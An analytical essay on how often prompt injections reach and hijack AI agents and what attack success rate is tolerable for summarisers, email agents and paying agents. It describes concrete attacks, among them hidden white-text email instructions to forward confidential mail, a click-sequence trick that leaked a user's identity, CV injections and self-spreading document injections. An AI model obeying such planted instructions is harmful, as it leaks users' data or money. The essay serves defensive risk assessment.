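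Many matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, requests to summarise a page in a certain way, and attempts to promote a business. Some site owners wanted to keep AI systems away, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading. Only a few injections aimed to steal data or delete files, and these were crude. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers published in 2025.

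Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. But the post gives no counts, so the 32% could represent a small number of pages, and readers can't calculate an exposure rate from it.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) do give counts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, for nearly 4,000 phrases and validated the matches. They found injections on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. The next table shows the aims of these injections and of others they found through two search engines for internet-connected servers. Some pages appear in more than one row.

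| Aim of the injection | Example | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the AI system's output | Return random numbers | 6,987 |
| Restrict the reuse of content | Do not train on this page | 3,358 |
| Expose AI visitors | Include a certain word in the reply | 2,356 |
| Promote a product, source or person | Give only a positive review | 1,257 |
| Run a destructive command | Delete a database table | 141 |
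| Reveal secrets or standing instructions | Disclose the system prompt | 10 |

Most of these injections would annoy an agent's user more than harm them, and many protect the site's own content. The last two rows come closest to the hijackings that worry security teams. Even if all the pages in those rows had come from Common Crawl, they would make up only about one page in eight million. Promotional injections, which could influence what a shopping agent buys, would make up about one page in a million.

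Few of the injections are likely to work. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different injections. The two closed commercial models followed the injection in 0.6% of trials. At eight injected pages per million, a comparable model reading pages at random would follow an injection about once in 20 million pages. Across the million users in the illustration, this would happen a few hundred times a year, usually producing something like a summary full of random numbers. The estimate is rough because the test gave rare and common injections equal weight, and because a summariser has no tools to misuse.

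Pages in an archive also differ from the pages people visit. Khodayari and colleagues found injections less often on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, so ordinary browsing probably involves less exposure than the average across the archive. Job listing and shopping sites were exceptions, and even some popular ones had higher rates.

The true rate could be much higher because the data has other gaps. A search for known English phrases misses injections in other languages or with unusual wording. Common Crawl contains no email and little social media. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and give everyone else, including the crawler, an ordinary page. In July 2026 Willison described an attack on Anthropic's Claude that used a page shown only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude.

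For an agent that browses well-known public sites, a rate of one harmful and workable injection per million pages looks pessimistic on this evidence, and one per 10,000 looks very pessimistic. But the evidence is from late 2025 and early 2026, when few people used agents that could spend money. It also applies only to injections left on public pages for any agent that visits.

### The average user and the targeted one

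The 73 hijackings in the illustration amount to one per 100 million pages read. An average user has about a one in 13,700 chance of a hijacking over a year. Both figures seem small enough to ignore.

They do not apply to a user an attacker has singled out, because the attacker can send that person's agent as many injections as they like. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of hijacking the agent. At 0.2% per attempt, the chance is 18%. Agents usually resist repeated attempts somewhat better than this, unless the attacker learns from the failures.

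Suppose attackers made 100 attempts on each of 100 people among the million users. At the 1% rate, they would hijack about 63 of those people's agents, nearly as many as they hijack among all the other users. The average risk per user would still be only about one in 7,400, so a vendor that reported the average would badly mislead the 100 targets about their own risk. The targets are also likely to have more to lose, since attackers have a reason to choose people with access to money or secrets.

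To keep a targeted user's risk below 1% over 100 attempts, attacks on an agent would have to succeed no more than about 0.01% of the time. Testers would need around 30,000 independent attempts with no successes to establish such a rate, but Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 had only 1,290 attempts.

### What security experts and vendors accept

Willison has argued for years that even a small percentage of successful attacks is too many. In a June note (Willison, 2025), he disputes the argument that a defence that works 99% of the time is worth having because no security fix is perfect. His counterexample is SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a website's form and the database executes it. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the programmer's command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text can never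 run as a command. This defence works every time if the programmer applies it correctly, and a programmer who forgets to use it can fix the mistake. If it worked only 99% of the time, Willison writes, nothing that relies on such a database would be safe.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison makes the same point about products that claim to detect 95% of prompt injections. He writes that in web security "95% is very much a failing grade".

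The argument is strongest if the 1% of attacks that succeed are particular texts that work nearly every time, because an attacker who tests texts in advance will send only those. It is weaker if success is mostly luck and the attacker has only a few tries. Banks and shops also tolerate fraud defences that work far less than 99% of the time, because they can limit and absorb the losses.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in its December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why prompt injection may never be completely fixed. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database treats commands and data differently, but a language model doesn't. He therefore tells organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to distrust any product that claims to stop them. If a system's security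 can't tolerate the remaining risk, he concludes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models).

Willison wants a defence that always works, and David C doubts that anyone can build one into the model. But both conclude that designers should restrict what an agent can do after it has read something untrustworthy. David C borrows a rule from an online exchange between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

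Anthropic calls a 1% success rate "meaningful risk" but does not give a rate at which the risk would stop being significant. The calculation above supports its caution, since 1% could mean a few dozen hijackings a year or many thousands.

OpenAI does not name an acceptable rate either. In the March 2026 post, it instead describes an expectation that dangerous actions and transfers of sensitive information "should not happen silently or without appropriate safeguards". An agent that attackers often fooled could still meet this expectation if something reliably caught the resulting actions. An agent fooled by only one attack in a thousand could fail to meet it if that attack sent out a confidential file without anyone noticing. The expectation is sensible, but "appropriate" is vague enough that a confirmation request the user approves by habit would arguably satisfy it.

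### Standards for an acceptable rate

Since none of these positions includes a threshold, whoever deploys an agent has to choose a standard. The most lenient one allows attackers to hijack the agent as often as they deceive a typical person. This standard is defensible when an agent takes over an employee's work, because the employer is no worse off if the agent faces the same attacks with the same consequences and fails no more often.

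Those conditions rarely hold, because one injection can hijack thousands of copies of an agent and because the human rate depends heavily on the email. The standard also becomes more lenient as attackers get better at deceiving people. Sometimes people do so badly that beating them means little. When Anthropic compared Claude Code's auto mode with paid testers, the testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands and auto mode allowed 11%. An automated reviewer that allowed 80% would also have beaten the testers. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it would still let 11% of the dangerous actions through.

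Requiring the agent to do as well as a trained person is closer to OpenAI's goal of an agent that people can trust like a security-aware colleague, and most employers would expect as much of a new member of staff. But the average trained employee is hardly a stricter standard than the typical one, because ordinary phishing training reduced clicking by only 1.7 percentage points at the medical centre in San Diego. If "trained" means a security professional, the standard is much more demanding, though none of the large phishing studies measured how often security professionals fall for a well-made attack.

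A third possibility is to require that using the agent be no riskier than doing the task unaided. Most users would probably want this. It also accounts for injections in hidden text, which can't affect a person who never sees them.

Suppose an employee receives ten convincing phishing emails a year and does something harmful in response to 4% of them. That is 0.4 harmful actions a year. An agent that falls for 1% of the same emails takes 0.1. If the agent also encounters 20 hidden injections that the employee would never have noticed, and 1% of those succeed, they add 0.2. The agent's total is then 0.3, still below the employee's. With 40 hidden injections, the total would be 0.5, which is above the employee's, even though attacks on the agent still succeed 1% of the time, a quarter of the employee's rate.

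Hardly anybody has the data to compare an agent with a person doing the same work alone. A vendor can measure how its agent performs, but not what the user would have done without it. Anthropic says its research suggests that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval does, but it compared two ways of supervising an agent and didn't include people working without one.

The owner of an agent could instead set a loss budget, which requires no comparison with humans. Card issuers accept some fraud as a cost of doing business and act when it exceeds what they planned for. Du and colleagues trace the idea in computer security to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, which proposed including an acceptable level of risk in decisions about who can access what.

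The owner can rearrange the expected-loss calculation to find the highest success rate that the budget allows. The same million users might meet one workable injection per million pages, with containment failing in one hijacking out of five and each failure costing $1,000. A budget of $100,000 a year would then allow a success rate of up to 6.8%. If one page in 10,000 carried a workable injection, the same budget would allow only 0.068%, so a single-digit rate that was acceptable in the first case could be up to 100 times too high.

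Of these standards, only this one uses everything the owner knows about the deployment. It also shows which unknown matters most. It works best for losses that are financial, limited in size and spread over many customers. It works badly for a leaked medical record, which has no agreed price. It also works badly for a single injection that hijacks most of the agents on one day, because the owner can learn little from an average over many years about whether they would survive that day. The standard may also be unfair if the vendor sets the budget and the users bear the losses.

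The strictest standard tolerates no irreversible acts, which is close to Willison's current position. In June 2026 he wrote that the developers' efforts to train their models against injections appeared to be making attacks much harder, but that he still wouldn't recommend a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. Under this standard, no success rate is low enough, and something other than the model has to prevent the act.

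A recent attack on auto mode supports this caution. None of the 720 injection attempts in Trajectory Labs' test had succeeded against Claude models with auto mode. But in August 2026 Willison described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says it works 80% of the time. In this attack, Claude Code unpacks an archive from the web and then runs code that loads a malicious file from the archive. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt. Willison accepts a reader's point that this isn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never obeys an instruction from the attacker. But the damage would be the same, and a test of injections would not have predicted this attack.

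Taken literally, the standard would rule out a lot of useful work. Sending an email or disclosing information can't be undone, and employers let people do irreversible things every day. It is more practical to apply the standard only to acts that are both irreversible and serious, and to use a loss budget for the rest. The owner then has to decide in advance which acts count as serious, which is easier for payments than for information.

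### A summariser that only reads

An agent that only summarises public web pages, with no access to accounts or private data and no way to send anything, can at worst mislead its user. To judge that risk, the owner needs to know how often an injection changes the summary, how common injections are on the kind of page the agent reads, and what the user does with the summary.

Khodayari and colleagues tested almost exactly this task. The small open models followed 8% of the injections when they received the page as plain text, while larger and commercial models followed 2.4% to 3.4%. Across all 13 models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for a snapshot that preserved the page's structure, probably because plain text removes the signs that a sentence was invisible to human readers. The rate was also 1.1% for the page's full code, but the code was so long that a fifth of the runs ended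 in an error.

A single-digit rate is tolerable for such a summariser because injections are rare on ordinary pages, most existing ones produce obvious nonsense, and the reader can open the original.

The answer changes if the summary is used to make a decision that could benefit the author of the text. David C gives the example of a candidate who hides an instruction in their CV telling a recruitment system to approve them for interview. The exposure rate is then the share of candidates who try this, which could easily be thousands of times higher than the rate on the web. If 50 of 1,000 applicants hid an injection, a model that followed 8% of them would wrongly favour four people. At 0.6%, it would wrongly favour about one person every three hiring rounds. The employer could tolerate the lower rate if someone read the chosen CVs before the interviews.

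Access to private data has a larger effect on whether a single-digit success rate is tolerable. Claude's chat assistant can remember facts from earlier conversations. To keep attackers from making it leak secrets by adding them to a web address, Anthropic let it open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and links on pages it had already opened. As Willison recounts, Ayush Paul used those links to get around the restriction. He built a site that told AI visitors to identify their user by clicking through an alphabetical directory, one letter at a time. The sequence of clicks revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

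The assistant leaked the data just by reading web pages. Before calling an agent "read-only", its owner should check whether outsiders could see the addresses it requests. If they could, and the agent has access to confidential information, an attack success rate of a few percent is too high.

### An email agent that can send

Web crawls are almost no help in estimating how often an email agent will face injections, because anyone who knows the address can send one. In a typical attack described by Anthropic, a user asks the agent to reply to some meeting requests. Another email, which looks like an enquiry from a supplier, contains an instruction to forward every email with the word "confidential" to an outside address. The instruction is in white text on a white background, so the user never sees it.

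The most important figure is the success rate after many attempts by an attacker who can adapt, ideally measured for the best single attack with the product's own safeguards on. The owner also needs to know what is in the mailbox, how many messages come from strangers, and how often a person or a program would stop a harmful outgoing email.

In one encouraging public experiment, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to extract a secret. According to Willison, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody succeeded. The assistant had standing instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email.

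If the 6,000 attempts had been independent and typical of real attacks, the true success rate would be at most about 0.05%. Even then, 100 attempts on one person could have up to a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. The contestants may also have been less skilled or patient than professional criminals. Willison concludes that 6,000 failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail.

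Email agents can also pass an injection on. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot copy them into the next document it helped to write, where they could take effect again. An email agent could spread an injection much faster. Suppose every hijacked agent sends the injection to 50 contacts who use the same agent, and each of their agents reads it once. At a 1% success rate, each hijacking leads to half a new one on average, and the outbreak dies out after about two hijackings in total, counting the first. At 3%, each hijacking leads to 1.5 new ones on average, and the number keeps growing until somebody stops it. The outbreak keeps growing only above 2% in this example, so two agents with low single-digit rates could produce very different outcomes.

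A single-digit rate per attempt is too high for an agent that reads strangers' emails, can search the whole mailbox and sends messages without a check. Google says in a post about Workspace that injection is not a problem one can "solve" and move on from, so waiting for an agent that doesn't need the check would be unwise.

The same agent could be acceptable if it only wrote drafts and the user sent them. OpenAI often designs its agents to ask before they send an email, which helps if requests are rare enough for the user to read them properly. David C recommends a stricter rule. After reading a stranger's email, the agent would have only the stranger's privileges, so it could draft an answer from the contents of that email but couldn't look up anything else in the mailbox. That would prevent the theft of the confidential emails even if the injection worked every time. It would also prevent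 the agent from checking the user's calendar to answer a meeting request, which some users would find too restrictive.

Automatic replies from a mailbox with little sensitive content would become a reasonable risk if a vendor showed that it blocked new injections before they spread and that an adaptive attacker with hundreds of attempts almost never succeeded. A lawyer's or chief executive's mailbox would still need the check.

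### An agent that can pay

Losses are easiest to calculate for payments, because they are in money and software can limit them. The calculation needs four figures: the most the agent can spend before somebody notices, the share of fraudulent payments the bank would recover or refund, the exposure rate on the sites where the agent shops, and the success rate of attacks that try to trigger a payment. An average success rate across all types of attack won't do, because an agent may be better at refusing to forward a document than at spotting a false invoice.

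If one page in 10,000 carries a workable injection, which is a pessimistic assumption, a shopping agent that reads 20 pages a day will encounter one about 0.73 times a year. Suppose 1% of injections succeed, and the agent has a $200 spending limit with no refund for losses. The expected loss is then at most $1.46 a year, which many people would pay for the convenience. If the agent had access to $20,000 in savings, the expected loss could reach $146 a year, and the user would have about a one in 137 chance each year of losing all their savings in the account.

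For the user with the $200 limit, a single-digit rate is tolerable. Even at 9%, the expected loss is only about $13 a year, and the worst case is a manageable $200. For the user with the savings account, lowering the rate from 1% to 0.2% reduces the expected loss to $29, but the worst case is still $20,000. That user would do better to lower the limit than to look for a more resistant agent.

The company that offers the agent has to consider the worst day across all its customers. If a rehearsed injection hijacked 900 of 1,000 agents, each with a $200 limit, the loss would be $180,000. RATION, Du and colleagues' system, can limit each transfer and the total within a task, but a limit across customers would have to come from the payment system. The company would also need a way to suspend all payments quickly when many agents suddenly start paying the same new recipient.

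No published attack success rate would justify letting an agent make large transfers alone when the bank can't reverse them. A business might want an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices, some for hundreds of thousands of dollars. An attacker has good reason to try 100 times for that much money, and one success could cost the business more than the agent saves in years. The agent could still prepare these payments, and it could pay an existing supplier automatically if the account number matched the one on file and the amount matched an order that a person had approved. A change to a supplier's bank details should go to someone who will phone the supplier on a number the company already had.
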